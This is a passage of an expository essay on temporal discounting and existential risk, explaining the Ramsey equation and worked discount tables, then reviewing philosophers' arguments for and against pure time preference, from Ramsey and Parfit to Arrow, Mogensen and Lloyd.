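# Temporal discounting and the argument that distant existential risks deserve less present concern

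## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Temporal discounting means giving a benefit or a harm less weight the later it comes. Individuals do it when they take a smaller sum today over a larger one next year. Governments do it by rule when they compare the cost of a dam with benefits that arrive over the following decades. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Some people apply discounting to existential risks. In the simplest version, they argue that because a threat is decades away, it deserves less concern now than the same threat would if it were close.

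The argument requires a premise linking how far off a risk is to how much concern it deserves now. Four different claims can serve as that premise, and it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

1. Later welfare counts for less. A year of pain in 2090 matters less than the same year of pain today, only because it comes later. This is pure time preference.
2. Later people will be richer. An extra unit of goods does less for a rich person than for a poor one, so a loss of goods in 2090 is a smaller misfortune than the same loss today. This is the growth claim.
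3. There may be no later people. If something else has already wiped out humanity by 2070, nobody will be there in 2090 to enjoy whatever people today set aside for them. This is the survival claim.
4. The threat arrives late, so action can wait. The harm may matter as much as any harm today, but the work of preventing it can start later. This is the timing claim.

### The weight of a harm and the date of an action

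Pure time preference, the growth claim and the survival claim all bear on how much a future harm should weigh in a decision that someone makes today. The timing claim has a different subject, namely when to do the preventive work. A simple inequality keeps the two apart. Let H be the size of a loss at date t, and w(t) the weight that a person today gives to losses at that date. Let p(s) be the amount by which work at some earlier date s lowers the probability of the loss, and C(s) the cost of that work, measured in the same units as the loss. The work is worth doing if

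p(s) · w(t) · H > C(s).

The weight claims all hold that w(t) should be smaller. The timing claim does not change w(t) but compares different values of s, because work in 2060 might cost less than work today or achieve more.

Suppose astronomers find an asteroid that will hit the Earth in 2090 and kill everyone. One person counts deaths in 2090 as much as deaths this year, but she refuses to fund a deflector before 2070 because she thinks it takes ten years to build and the engineers of 2070 will build a better one. Her neighbour gives those deaths a tenth of the weight but wants work to start now. He believes the asteroid will be within reach of a rocket only this year, and that even at a tenth of the weight, everyone's death outweighs the price of a rocket. Both positions are consistent, because whether later deaths count for less is a separate question from whether work can wait.

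A discount rate also applies to the cost of the work, so a high rate makes a bill due in 2070 look cheaper than the same bill due today. That gives a person who discounts heavily some reason to postpone the work, but this reason is about cost, and other facts can outweigh it, such as a rocket having only one launch window.

Philosophers sometimes argue that when people live should affect how much weight we give them. In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, Beard and Kaczmarek start from the fact that causes run only forward in time, so people alive now can help themselves and their successors, but their successors cannot help them. They compare this to a mining disaster in which miners are trapped in two shafts, A and B, joined by a tunnel so steep that a rescuer can pass only from A to B. Miners in B can get help from both shafts, but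 miners in A can get help only from their own. They conclude that a rescuer in A should care more about the miners in A, and that people today likewise have reason to care more about the present, which nobody else can look after.

Beard and Kaczmarek use the claim that "others will be able to deal with it later" to justify giving later people's welfare less weight, while a defender of waiting would use it to justify starting later. They mention, but leave for future work, a case in which a crystal ball reveals that later people will be able to help but won't. Someone who was waiting only for those people to act would then lose their reason to wait. Someone who gives later people's welfare less weight may have other grounds for doing so, and would need to say whether the news changes them.

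### Discount factors, discount rates and the Ramsey equation

In economists' standard notation, a discount factor is the weight given today to one unit of benefit or harm at a later date. The philosopher Hilary Greaves defines the discount factor for consumption through a trade in *Discounting for climate change*, a survey of the debate over climate policy. A project takes k units of consumption from society today and returns one unit after a time t. "Consumption" covers the goods people buy and also things like clean air, as far as economists can put a price on them. The discount factor R(t) is the value of k at which the trade stops being worthwhile. If society should give up at most £55 today for a benefit of £100 in twenty years, then R(20) is 0.55.

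The discount rate r is the yearly rate at which that factor falls:

r = −(1/R) · dR/dt.

If the rate stays the same from year to year, this gives

R(t) = exp(−rt),

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. With r at 3 per cent and t at twenty years, R is exp(−0.6), or about 0.55. Another twenty years multiplies the factor by 0.55 again and brings it down to about 0.30. The calculation is compound interest run backwards.

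The unit being discounted may be money or the welfare that someone gets from it, and the distinction matters. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher whose work began the modern theory, already insisted on it. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) pointed out that a person who can lend money at a rate r must discount money at r, because he can exchange a pound now for a pound plus interest next year. His rate for welfare may be quite different, since the benefit he gets from an extra pound changes as his spending rises or falls.

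The Ramsey equation ties the two rates together:

r = δ + ηg.

Take a trainee nurse who is wondering what £100 in twenty years' time is worth to her now.

- g is the yearly growth of consumption. She expects to spend about 2 per cent more each year as she moves up the pay scale, so g is 2 per cent.
- η (eta) measures how fast the benefit of an extra pound shrinks as a person gets richer. With η at 1, a 1 per cent rise in consumption makes the extra pound worth about 1 per cent less to her, and a doubling of consumption halves its worth. With η at 2, a doubling cuts its worth to a quarter.
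- δ (delta) is her rate of pure time preference. Toothache is a good test for it, because a promotion does not make a toothache hurt less. If she minds a toothache in twenty years less than an equally certain and equally bad one today, merely because it is later, δ is positive. Say that it is 1 per cent.
- r is the resulting discount rate on money or goods: 1 + 1 × 2, or 3 per cent.

At that rate the £100 is worth about £55 to her today. Most of the reduction comes from the fact that she expects to be richer, which alone would reduce the value to £67. The toothache keeps about 82 per cent of its weight because only δ applies to it.

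The equation comes from asking when the trade in Greaves's definition leaves society neither better nor worse off. She works with a measure of overall value that adds up the welfare of everyone at every date, after multiplying welfare at date t by a factor Δ(t) that falls at the rate δ. Write u′(c) for the welfare that one more unit of consumption brings to a person who already consumes c. Giving up k units now costs k · u′(c₀), where c₀ is consumption today. The unit that comes back later brings Δ(t) · u′(cₜ). The two sides balance when k equals

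R(t) = Δ(t) · u′(cₜ)/u′(c₀).

The factor Δ(t) falls at the rate δ, and the ratio of the two marginal benefits falls at the rate ηg. Their product falls at the rate δ + ηg, because rates of decline add when quantities are multiplied. If people expect to become poorer, g is negative, and the growth term raises the value of later goods relative to present ones.

This equation has no separate symbol for the survival claim. Economists who accept the claim usually add the yearly chance of extinction to δ, which causes some confusion because a chance of extinction is not a preference. The best-known case is the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change. Its δ of 0.1 per cent a year consists entirely of an assumed risk of human extinction, as Beard and Kaczmarek note. This is background risk, the part of extinction risk that the decision under study does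 not change.

Greaves collects the values that different authors have put into the equation. These are four of them, in per cent a year except for η:

| Publication | δ | η | g | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lebègue report, France, 2005 (first 30 years) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Stern, 2007 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Weitzman, 2007 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Nordhaus, 2008 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The French report gives no weight to pure time preference, yet its discount rate is 4 per cent, all of it from growth. Stern accepts growth and the chance of extinction as reasons to discount but rejects pure time preference. The American economists Martin Weitzman and William Nordhaus use the same growth term as the French report and add a positive rate of pure time preference. A high discount rate on goods therefore doesn't show that its author thinks later welfare is less important. The rate alone also doesn't determine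 whether particular preventive work should start this year or in twenty years.

### Pigou's telescope and Ramsey's two opinions

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the economist Arthur Pigou attributed people's neglect of the future to a defective "telescopic faculty" that makes them see later pleasures as smaller than they are. He thought the state should do something to protect the future against the effects of "our irrational discounting and of our preference for ourselves over our ...". He saw a valid case for encouraging investments whose returns begin only after many years, provided the government was competent. But he warned that if the state forced people to save more, they might work less, and forced saving could then shrink the resources it was meant to build up.

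Ramsey considered discounting in 1928 while asking how much of its income a nation should save. He assumed that the nation does not discount later enjoyments in comparison with earlier ones. Such discounting, he wrote, is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". In the second part of the paper, he works out what happens if a community discounts anyway. His example is a rate of about 0.7 per cent a year, at which welfare today counts for twice as much as welfare a century later and four times as much as welfare two centuries later.

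Ramsey's paper does not contain the equation that bears his name, as Beard and Kaczmarek point out. It showed that, on the best path of saving, the benefit of an extra unit of consumption falls each year at the interest rate minus the discount rate on welfare. To get the equation, later economists only had to write this rate of decline as ηg and rearrange the terms.

Ramsey's verdict covers only pure time preference. He assumed that no misfortune would sweep away what the nation had saved, and he named wars and earthquakes as the most serious factor he had left out. According to Beard and Kaczmarek, John Maynard Keynes had suggested to him that people might discount future welfare by the probability that it never materialises. Ramsey neither adopted the suggestion nor argued against it.

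Three years earlier he had sounded quite different. In a 1925 talk to the Apostles, a Cambridge discussion society, he said that the size of the heavens did not humble him. *Cambridge Philosophers* (Mellor 2022) reproduces a passage in which he says that stars are big but cannot think or love, and that he cares far more about thought and love than about size. He pictured the world in perspective, with human beings in the foreground and the stars as small as threepenny bits. He then added: "I apply my perspective not merely to space but also to time." The world will one day cool and everything will die, he said, but that is a long way off, and after compound discounting its present value is "almost nothing". The talk appeared in print in 1931, after his death, so people often cite it under that year and may take it for a later change of mind.

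Ramsey's remark is very nearly the full argument from distance, since it includes both the end of all life and a discount rate. It concerns how much weight to give the cooling of the world. He was not proposing that anyone delay work on it, since he had no such work in view. It is harder to say whether he was discounting for pure time preference or for growth. His mention of perspective suggests pure time preference, because a coin held close looks bigger than a star only because of where the viewer stands. His mention of compounding would fit growth equally well.

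Scholars disagree about how to reconcile Ramsey's talk with his 1928 paper. Beard and Kaczmarek suspect that the severe sentence in the paper merely repeated Pigou's orthodoxy, which gave Ramsey a coherent moral framework for his mathematics. In *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, Dasgupta (2023) considers whether Ramsey changed his mind or presented a more respectable view for a journal. He prefers an explanation that the economist Ken-Ichi Akao suggested to him, in which Ramsey gave his personal discount rate in the after-dinner talk and the rate for public decisions in the paper. If Akao is right, Ramsey could hold both opinions at once, and a person's lack of feeling about the far future implies nothing about what a government owes to it.

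### The questions that the claims leave

Pure time preference raises the ethical question of whether the date of a person's suffering can be a reason for anyone, including a government, to give it less weight. Anyone who answers yes also has to choose a discount rate and accept its effects over fifty or two hundred years.

The growth claim depends on a forecast, so anyone who relies on it must say how sure they are that later people will be richer, including in futures where things go badly. The term ηg reflects how much less a richer person gains from one more unit of goods. Whether it applies to a harm that leaves nobody alive is a separate question.

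The survival claim depends largely on how large the background risk is, whether it will stay constant from century to century, and how to treat the part of it that people could remove.

The timing claim raises practical questions about how long the preventive work takes, whether anyone knows when it must be finished, and whether the people expected to do it later will still be able to if nobody has begun.

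## What a discount rate does to a future catastrophe

At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a harm ten years away keeps about 90 per cent of its weight, and a harm five hundred years away keeps less than 1 per cent. The table gives the discount factor exp(−δt) for three rates of pure time preference.

| Years from now | δ = 0.1% | δ = 1% | δ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.741 |
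| 50 | 0.951 | 0.607 | 0.223 |
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.368 | 0.050 |
| 500 | 0.607 | 0.0067 | 0.0000003 |

The discount factor depends only on the product of rate and time, so 0.607 appears twice, for fifty years at 1 per cent and for five hundred years at 0.1 per cent. The lowest rate is Stern's, although he uses it to represent a chance of extinction, and Nordhaus used 1 per cent. The 3 per cent column is a severe test, because the highest δ among the authors Greaves lists is Weitzman's 2 per cent.

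### Losing everything after a given date

Extinction removes the value of every later year as well as the year in which it happens, so a single discount factor can't measure the loss. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord draws humanity's future as a curve showing how much value exists at each moment. The value of the future is the area under the curve, and extinction in year T removes all the area to the right of T. A discount rate lowers the curve by a larger proportion at later times.

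Take the simplest curve, a flat one, in which the world's total welfare is the same amount v every year for as long as humanity lasts. Welfare in year t has the weight exp(−δt). Adding up the weighted welfare of every year after T gives

∫ v · exp(−δt) dt, from T to infinity, = exp(−δT) × v/δ.

The v/δ part can be understood through bank interest. At 1 per cent, a deposit of £100 pays £1 a year for ever, so that income is worth £100 today. Likewise, with δ at 1 per cent, an endless future is worth a hundred years of present welfare. The other part, exp(−δT), is the discount factor from the first table, and it appears because the loss begins in year T rather than today.

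For an extinction fifty years from now, measured in years of the whole world's present welfare:

| δ | Discount factor for year 50 | Value today of an endless future | Value today of everything after year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.951 | 1,000 years | 951 years |
| 1% | 0.607 | 100 years | 61 years |
| 3% | 0.223 | 33 years | 7.4 years |

The calculation assumes that lives are good on the whole and that it is a loss if good lives never happen. It leaves out the suffering of the people who die. An existential catastrophe short of extinction causes a proportionally smaller loss, so a permanent collapse to half of today's welfare would halve these figures.

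Humanity won't last forever, but assuming that it will makes almost no difference at these rates. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) collects several estimates of how long humanity might survive. One study, which considers only natural risks and uses the 200,000 years that the species has already lasted, puts the figure at 87,000 years or more. The typical lifespan of similar species suggests about a million years, and the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion. The longest of these futures is more than ten thousand times the shortest, yet all of them give the same 951 years at a δ of 0.1 per cent, because the discount factor has fallen to around 10⁻³⁸ by year 87,000. At 3 per cent, the next hundred years hold 95 per cent of the value of the entire future.

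Raising δ from 0.1 to 3 per cent divides the loss by about 128. The discount factor at the date of the catastrophe drops from 0.951 to 0.223, which reduces the loss by a factor of 4.3. The remaining factor of 30 comes from discounting the years after the catastrophe more heavily, which reduces the value of the future it destroys from a thousand years' worth to thirty-three.

Discounting shrinks the loss from extinction even if extinction happens tonight. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the entire future from tomorrow onwards is worth thirty-three years of present welfare. Moving the catastrophe fifty years away reduces the loss to 7.4 years, but this is a much smaller reduction than the one from an undiscounted future to thirty-three years. People who say that a threat deserves little concern because it is decades away are pointing to the delay, which accounts for the smaller reduction.

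A higher discount rate gives a future catastrophe less present weight, both because the catastrophe is distant and because the future it would destroy counts for less. When the rate rises from 0.1 to 3 per cent, the shrinking of the future has the larger effect for catastrophes less than about 117 years away, and distance has the larger effect for later ones. When the rate rises from 1 to 3 per cent, the two effects are nearly equal for a catastrophe fifty years away. Distance reduces its weight by a factor of 2.7, and the shrinking of the future reduces it by a factor of 3.

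### What one percentage point is worth

Preventive work seldom removes a risk completely. Suppose it lowers the chance of extinction in year 50 by one percentage point, say from 5 per cent to 4. The work is then worth a hundredth of the loss, or 9.5 years of the world's welfare at a δ of 0.1 per cent, about seven months at 1 per cent and 27 days at 3 per cent.

Twenty-seven days for each of the eight billion people alive comes to about 600 million years of life. A comparison with ordinary programmes must also discount the benefit of saving somebody today. A child who escapes malaria and lives for another sixty years gains about 58 discounted years at 0.1 per cent and about 28 at 3 per cent. One percentage point is therefore worth as much as saving 1.3 billion such children at 0.1 per cent, 108 million at 1 per cent and 21 million at 3 per cent.

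Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, as their benchmark for the most good that money can do in the near future. Saving 21 million lives at that price would cost about $86 billion, so even someone who discounts welfare at 3 per cent has strong reason to want that percentage point.

The 21 million lives are still tiny beside estimates made without discounting. The most restrictive figure that Greaves and MacAskill use is 10¹⁴ future lives, or ten billion lives a century on Earth for a million years. One percentage point of risk is then worth a trillion lives, more than forty thousand times the 21 million. Their main estimate is 10²⁴ lives, ten billion times higher. Most of the gap between a trillion and 21 million comes from raising δ from zero to 0.1 per cent, which divides the value by about 770. Raising it from there to 3 per cent divides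 the value by about another 60.

Discounting can reverse a decision when the reduction in risk is smaller. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) cite an estimate by Jason Matheny that a $20 billion asteroid defence would lower the chance of an extinction-level impact this century from one in a million to one in two million. They multiply that reduction by 10¹⁴ expected lives and get 50 million lives saved, at $400 each, a tenth of the price of saving a life with bednets. If the impact would come in year 50 and a δ of 0.1 per cent is applied to both projects, the defence saves the equivalent of about 65,000 children, at roughly $300,000 each. At 3 per cent it saves the equivalent of about 1,100. A person who accepts any of the three rates would buy the bednets.

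### When total welfare grows

So far the curve has been flat. The value function in Greaves's survey multiplies the welfare of an average person by the number of people alive, so total welfare can grow because there are more people or because each of them is better off. If it grows at a steady rate n, welfare in year t is v · exp(nt), and the loss becomes

exp(−(δ − n)T) × v/(δ − n), as long as n is less than δ.

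Growth in welfare at rate n (as distinct from g, the growth rate of consumption) has the same effect as lowering the discount rate δ by n. With δ at 3 per cent and n at 1 per cent, everything after year 50 is worth 18 years of present welfare, compared with 7.4 without growth. With δ at 1 per cent and n at 0.9 per cent, it is worth 951 years, the same as a future with constant welfare discounted at 0.1 per cent.

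Once n reaches δ, the formula no longer gives a finite value. Each later year adds at least as much discounted welfare as the present one, so the sum has no limit. This makes the calculation useless for choosing between policies, because cutting the risk of extinction by ten percentage points and cutting it by a millionth of a point both come out as infinitely valuable. Greaves describes the same problem for endless futures without discounting, where there may be no best plan and some plans can't be compared at all. Some economists count this in favour of a positive δ, but their argument concerns mathematical convenience more than the suffering of people in 2090. A positive δ also doesn't guarantee a finite sum, since growth can cancel it.

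Steady growth for ever is implausible, though. At 1 per cent a year, total welfare would multiply by about 10⁴³ in ten thousand years. Greaves and MacAskill cite a United Nations projection in which world population levels off at around 11 billion by 2100. If population rose from eight billion to 11 billion and each person's welfare stayed the same, the loss would increase by a factor of less than 1.4 at any discount rate. Settling other star systems would increase it much more. But if settlers spread outwards at a fixed speed, the volume they can reach grows only with the cube of time, and exp(−δt) eventually falls faster than any power of t rises. The loss would then be finite, though it could be enormous at a low δ.

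### Whether time preference leaves the duty almost intact

Many people who worry about extinction think they have to reject pure time preference. In a 2024 article in *The Monist*, Beard and Kaczmarek trace this belief to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* and to the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus, who agreed that a lower discount rate strengthens the case for cutting emissions. Beard and Kaczmarek argue that the climate debate is a poor guide to existential risk. Stern and Nordhaus were comparing two futures in which the economy keeps growing, a little faster now in one and a little faster later in the other, whereas an existential catastrophe may leave no future at all.

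They defend pure time preference on grounds of fairness between generations and draw two conclusions about it. First, it weakens the duty to prevent extinction when the alternative is to do nothing for future people, but they call the reduction "relatively small and unimportant". Second, it makes that duty far more important than the duty to maximise total future welfare. For example, a loss of 0.01 per cent of welfare in 100,000 years could be as large in absolute terms as losing half of all welfare today. They argue that a person with a time preference can disregard such a loss and still care whether anyone will exist.

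The claim about rank holds up well in their own example. Even at 0.1 per cent, the discount factor for year 100,000 is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. For other long-term aims, whether the claim holds depends on when the benefit begins. The next table compares one percentage point of extinction risk in year 50 with a permanent 1 per cent rise in everyone's welfare, starting at three dates. The values are again amounts of the whole world's present welfare.

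| Achievement | δ = 0.1% | δ = 1% | δ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point less risk of extinction in year 50 | 9.5 years | 7 months | 27 days |
| 1% more welfare from year 500 | 6.1 years | 2.5 days | 3 seconds |
| 1% more welfare from year 50 | 9.5 years | 7 months | 27 days |
| 1% more welfare from today | 10 years | 1 year | 4 months |

At a discount rate of 0.1 per cent, preventing extinction is about one and a half times as valuable as the improvement that starts in year 500. At 3 per cent, it is some 700,000 times as valuable. The discount rate does not change the value of preventing extinction relative to the improvement that starts in year 50. Preventing extinction is nearly equal in value to the improvement that starts today at 0.1 per cent, but at 3 per cent the improvement is more than four times as valuable.

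Beard and Kaczmarek attribute the higher rank to size. They argue that extinction is a large change relative to all future welfare, while a person with a time preference can disregard only marginal losses. But a discount factor multiplies large and small changes at the same date by the same number. Extinction in year 50 keeps some of its weight because it removes the years from 50 to 100 as well as the distant ones, whereas an improvement that begins in year 500 adds nothing to those earlier years. Their claim about rank is therefore true of aims whose benefits would begin later than the catastrophe.

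How preventing extinction ranked before any discounting is also less clear than they suggest. They present the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper on "astronomical waste" as a case for reaching an advanced, space-faring civilisation as fast as possible. But *Beyond Existential Risk*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, quotes the same paper as making the reduction of existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four" for a risk-neutral utilitarian who adds up everyone's welfare. *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes that ranking and argues that many other ways of improving the long-term future rival reducing existential risk in expected value. If so, a discount rate would move preventing extinction above some of those alternatives and below others.

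The claim that the duty weakens only slightly is much harder to defend. As δ rises from 0.1 to 3 per cent, the value of one percentage point falls from 9.5 years of the world's welfare to 27 days. Over the same range, extinction prevention gains its enormous lead over the improvement that starts in year 500. Extinction prevention can therefore rank higher among long-term aims even as its weight falls by a factor of more than a hundred, and a government choosing between an asteroid defence and bednets needs to know the weight. The weakening is small only if δ stays very close to 0.1 per cent and the comparison starts there. Compared with no discounting, even a rate of 0.1 per cent reduces the value of a million-year future to that of about a thousand years.

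Beard and Kaczmarek do not give a value for δ, and their conclusion might still hold if concern for the future fell for a while and then levelled off. If the weight on later welfare never dropped below a tenth, for example, a million-year future would still be worth at least 100,000 years of present welfare, and preventing extinction would remain far more valuable than any ordinary programme. With a constant δ, however, the weight keeps falling towards zero.

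## Whether later welfare may count for less

Most philosophers who have written about public decisions think it is a mistake to give a person's suffering less weight because of its date alone, while economists are divided. Lloyd (2021) defends a version of the practice in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, but quotes Toby Ord's remark that philosophers are "nearly unanimous in rejecting" it.

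### Impartiality between dates

The main argument for setting δ at zero is impartiality. Suppose a doctor can cure a patient's headache this year or cure an equally bad one in forty years, and the patient's circumstances and what she deserves are the same in both years. It is hard to see why one cure would do more good than the other. Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, lists writers who treat this impartiality as an axiom, including the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, Ramsey, Pigou, the economist Roy Harrod and, more recently, the philosopher John Broome and the economist Partha Dasgupta.

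Some critics of utilitarianism also hold that welfare shouldn't count for less merely because it comes later, although Nordhaus has suggested that this view is peculiar to British utilitarianism. Mogensen, in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, points out that John Rawls, the best-known critic of utilitarianism in the twentieth century, held it. Simon Caney, who also rejects utilitarianism, holds it too. He argues that a person's place in time doesn't make her more or less deserving, or her needs more or less pressing, and he compares discrimination by date with discrimination by race or gender.

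Mogensen agrees that later people have the same moral status as people today, but he denies that everyone must therefore care about both equally. He cares more about his wife than about anyone else, yet he doesn't believe that strangers have a lower status. His reason for caring more about her is agent-relative, meaning that it depends on who is acting and how they are related to the person who needs help. Caney's argument covers only agent-neutral reasons, which are the same for everybody.

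Whether a positive rate of pure time preference, δ, is defensible depends partly on what δ measures. If it measures how good or bad an outcome is, a positive value means that a headache in 2066 is less bad than the same headache now, and hardly anyone defends that. If it measures how much concern people today owe to others, a positive value could reflect a relationship between the generations. Kelleher (2017), in *Pure Time Preference in Intertemporal Welfare Economics*, argues that philosophers' standard account of pure time preference attributes to economists a commitment they need not accept. He concludes that pure time preference might be defensible in some circumstances, though he also sets out an argument that would defeat it if sound.

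### Parfit on what time stands in for

Appendix F of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) rejects six arguments for a social discount rate. Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen repeated some of its points in a 1992 paper. A recurring objection is that the arguments use time as a proxy for something else that matters, such as certainty, and that time is a poor proxy. Later benefits are often less certain, but a benefit due next year may be uncertain and one due in forty years nearly sure, so a rate based on dates misjudges both. Parfit wanted the calculation to use probabilities directly.

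He made a similar point about wealth. Even if later people are richer on average, some of them will be as poor as anyone now alive, and a discount rate gives their suffering less weight too. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that who would bear the burden of helping them also matters. Wealthy Victorians would have found it a heavy sacrifice to provide for the poor of today, while present-day billionaires could do it easily. By the same reasoning, the rich of 2090 should look after the poor of their own time.

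That reply is fair for poverty, which rich people can relieve when it arises, but it doesn't apply to extinction, because no rich survivors would be left to compensate anyone. Beard and Kaczmarek themselves note that an approaching catastrophe may leave later generations worse off than people today. Concern for equality would then be a reason to give later people more weight, and might even support a negative discount rate.

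They also accept part of Parfit's general point. They say that some arguments for discounting, taken one at a time, may really be arguments for discounting something other than time. They think the arguments are strongest as parts of a single theory about how people are placed in time.

### Sarah's two centuries and Ben's doughnuts

Cowen also argues from the Pareto principle, which holds that an outcome is better if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Greaves explains the argument with the example of Sarah, who could live in this century or the next. Her life would go slightly better then, and nobody else's life would change. By the Pareto principle, it is better if she lives later.

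A positive δ can reverse that ranking. If Sarah's life would have a value of 100 in this century and 105 a hundred years later, then at a discount rate of 1 per cent a year the later life counts for only 39, and the discounted total ranks the better outcome for Sarah as far worse. Any positive rate will reverse the ranking in some cases. The argument is strong against anyone who uses δ to measure how good outcomes are. Someone who uses δ to measure what people today owe to others can agree that Sarah's later life would be better and still claim to have less reason to promote it.

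Another difficulty is that, if earlier welfare always counts for more, then at a discount rate of 1 per cent a year a death five hundred years ago was 148 times as bad as a death today. Greaves calls this absurd. The alternative is to discount only the future, measured from the current date, but then people's judgements change as time passes, even if they learn nothing new.

Her example is Ben, who enjoys every doughnut equally. He gives each future day's enjoyment only 40 per cent of the weight he gives the day before's, and he counts past and present enjoyment in full. On Monday he must choose between one doughnut on Tuesday and two on Wednesday. He chooses the one on Tuesday, because it is worth 0.4 to him and the two on Wednesday are worth 2 × 0.16, or 0.32. On Wednesday he weighs both days equally and, as he could have predicted on Monday, wishes he had chosen the two.

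Greaves considers foreseeable regret less serious than foreseeable backtracking, in which a person makes a plan knowing that she will try to undo it before it is carried out. Ben never wants to reverse his choice while he can still do so.

A government that discounts as Ben does can make the same mistake about a catastrophe. Suppose preventive work reduces welfare by m units now and saves n units in fifty years. At 1 per cent, the government does the work only if 0.607 · n is greater than m. Fifty years later, it would approve of the work if n was greater than m. It will therefore regret refusing work for which n was between 1 and 1.65 times m, unless the catastrophe was extinction and nobody is left to regret it. At 3 per cent, the range extends to about 4.5 times m. If n is many times m, the government would approve of the work both now and in fifty years, so this inconsistency gives no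 excuse for neglecting it.

### Arrow and the burden of saving

The American economist Kenneth Arrow defended a positive δ by considering what would follow if δ were zero. He imagined an investment that only the first generation can make, where each unit it gives up brings a small benefit to every later generation, forever. Without discounting, the endless benefits outweigh any finite loss, so whatever the first generation invests, short of its entire income, it should invest more. Arrow called this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation" (quoted in Beard and Kaczmarek).

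He also calculated, according to Greaves, that under plausible-looking assumptions a δ of zero would require people to save more than two thirds of their income. A simple model shows how such a large share can arise. In an economy with a constant population, let every unit of capital earn the same yearly return r. If people save a share s of their income, capital and consumption both grow at the rate g = s · r. On the best path of saving, the return also satisfies the Ramsey equation, r = δ + ηg. Putting the two together gives

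s = (1 − δ/r)/η.

With δ at zero, people should save a share of their income equal to 1/η, so they should save less the faster the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. They should save two thirds of their income if η is 1.5, and nearly all of it as η falls towards 1. If η is 1.5 and the return is 6 per cent, raising δ from zero to 3 per cent reduces the share to one third.

Doubling η to 3 while leaving δ at zero has exactly the same effect, and is a standard reply to Arrow. Greaves reports that Dasgupta and others would rather assume that extra consumption loses its value faster (a higher η) than give up impartiality between dates (a δ of zero). Other economists point out that technical progress can lower the best rate of saving.

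Cowen, Parfit, Caney and others answer that Arrow's objection is to a different principle, that everybody must always produce the most value. A person can reject that principle and still believe that later welfare is just as valuable as present welfare. Many people think that a rich person may keep some of her money even when a poor stranger would gain more from it, and they don't conclude that the stranger's welfare is worth less. Similarly, limiting how much one generation must sacrifice for later ones doesn't require counting later welfare for less.

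Arrow's defenders can reply that the function economists maximise need not measure overall value. It may instead represent what someone thinks advisable, including a permissible partiality towards the present. His critics prefer to measure value impartially and add a separate principle that allows people to favour themselves. Greaves notes a reason to find Arrow's objection more persuasive than the familiar complaint that utilitarianism asks too much of the rich. Ordinary charity goes to people poorer than the donor, while saving for later generations usually benefits people who will be richer.

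The critics have the stronger case on extinction. Arrow worries about an investment that can absorb almost all of a generation's income to make later generations a little better off. The $20 billion asteroid defence in Matheny's estimate would cost each person alive $2.50, once, to keep everyone from being killed. That is not an unacceptable strain, even if bednets would be a better use of the money. The burden could become excessive if a duty to maximise welfare required the world to keep spending until it had removed all risk.

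A limit on sacrifice would stop that spending at some point. But the limit depends on how much people must give up, so it applies equally to a programme against a threat due next year and an equally expensive one against a threat due in 2090. It doesn't support the claim that a threat deserves less concern because it is distant.

### Children, grandchildren and strangers

Mogensen argues that family ties weaken with each generation, so people may give the welfare of later generations less weight. He calls this "discounting for kinship". The next generation consists of our children, or of nephews and nieces for those who have no children. The one after that consists of grandchildren, to whom people may be partial but to a lesser degree. The tie need not be biological, since the view covers whatever makes people treat one another as family.

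Parfit had already made two objections to this idea. He thought that fading ties would justify a discount rate that declines over time, whereas economists normally use a constant one. A child may have a much stronger claim on us than a grandchild, but it is hard to believe that the eleventh generation of descendants has a noticeably weaker claim than the tenth. He also held that "special relations make no moral difference" when we inflict grave harms.

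Mogensen answers the objection about grave harms with a version of the trolley problem, in which turning a trolley away from five people sends it towards one. He says your reasons against turning it are much stronger if that one person is your own child than if it is a stranger. He adds that the idea of inflicting harm is hard to apply to the far future. A major climate policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few centuries it may have changed the identity of everyone alive. On some accounts the policy can't have harmed those people, because without it they would never have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

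A more obvious difficulty is that most future people will be strangers to any particular person alive now, and a person's own family ties are no reason to care less about a stranger's grandchildren than about the stranger. Mogensen's solution is to treat the living as a group, a viewpoint from which "there are no strangers, present or future" (quoted in Beard and Kaczmarek). When a decision concerns the whole world, the next generation is collectively "our" children, and later generations are more distant relatives of present-day humanity.

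The economist Maya Eden examines whether governments need to adjust their calculations for family feeling, using a model in which people's welfare depends partly on what their descendants consume. If the social ranking gives future generations enough weight, such concern barely affects it. With a steadily growing population, each generation's concern for its children roughly cancels out its parents' concern for it. Her result doesn't refute Mogensen, because he asks what present people may favour, and anyone who uses a ranking that gives later generations substantial weight has already assumed much of the answer against him.

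Caring more about one's children than about later generations does not justify neglecting a threat that would kill those children. A child born in 2026 will be fifty in 2076, and her own children may still be at school. For anyone who discounts by kinship, an extinction in that year would kill the people with the strongest claim after those now living. The discount mainly reduces the weight of the generations that would have come afterwards. Suppose that concern is complete for our children and halves with each later generation, and that all generations are the same size. Grandchildren then count for a half, great-grandchildren for a quarter, and so on, so all the generations after our children together count for as much as one more generation of children. That is far less than a million years of future generations would count for without the discount, but extinction would still rank among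 the worst disasters.

### The bunker and the two towns

Lloyd makes a stronger claim than Mogensen. He holds that closeness in time always strengthens the duty to save people, whether or not they are relatives, and that it can require someone to save a smaller number of people nearer in time over a larger number further away. He calls this view Robust Temporalism and introduces it with a thought experiment.

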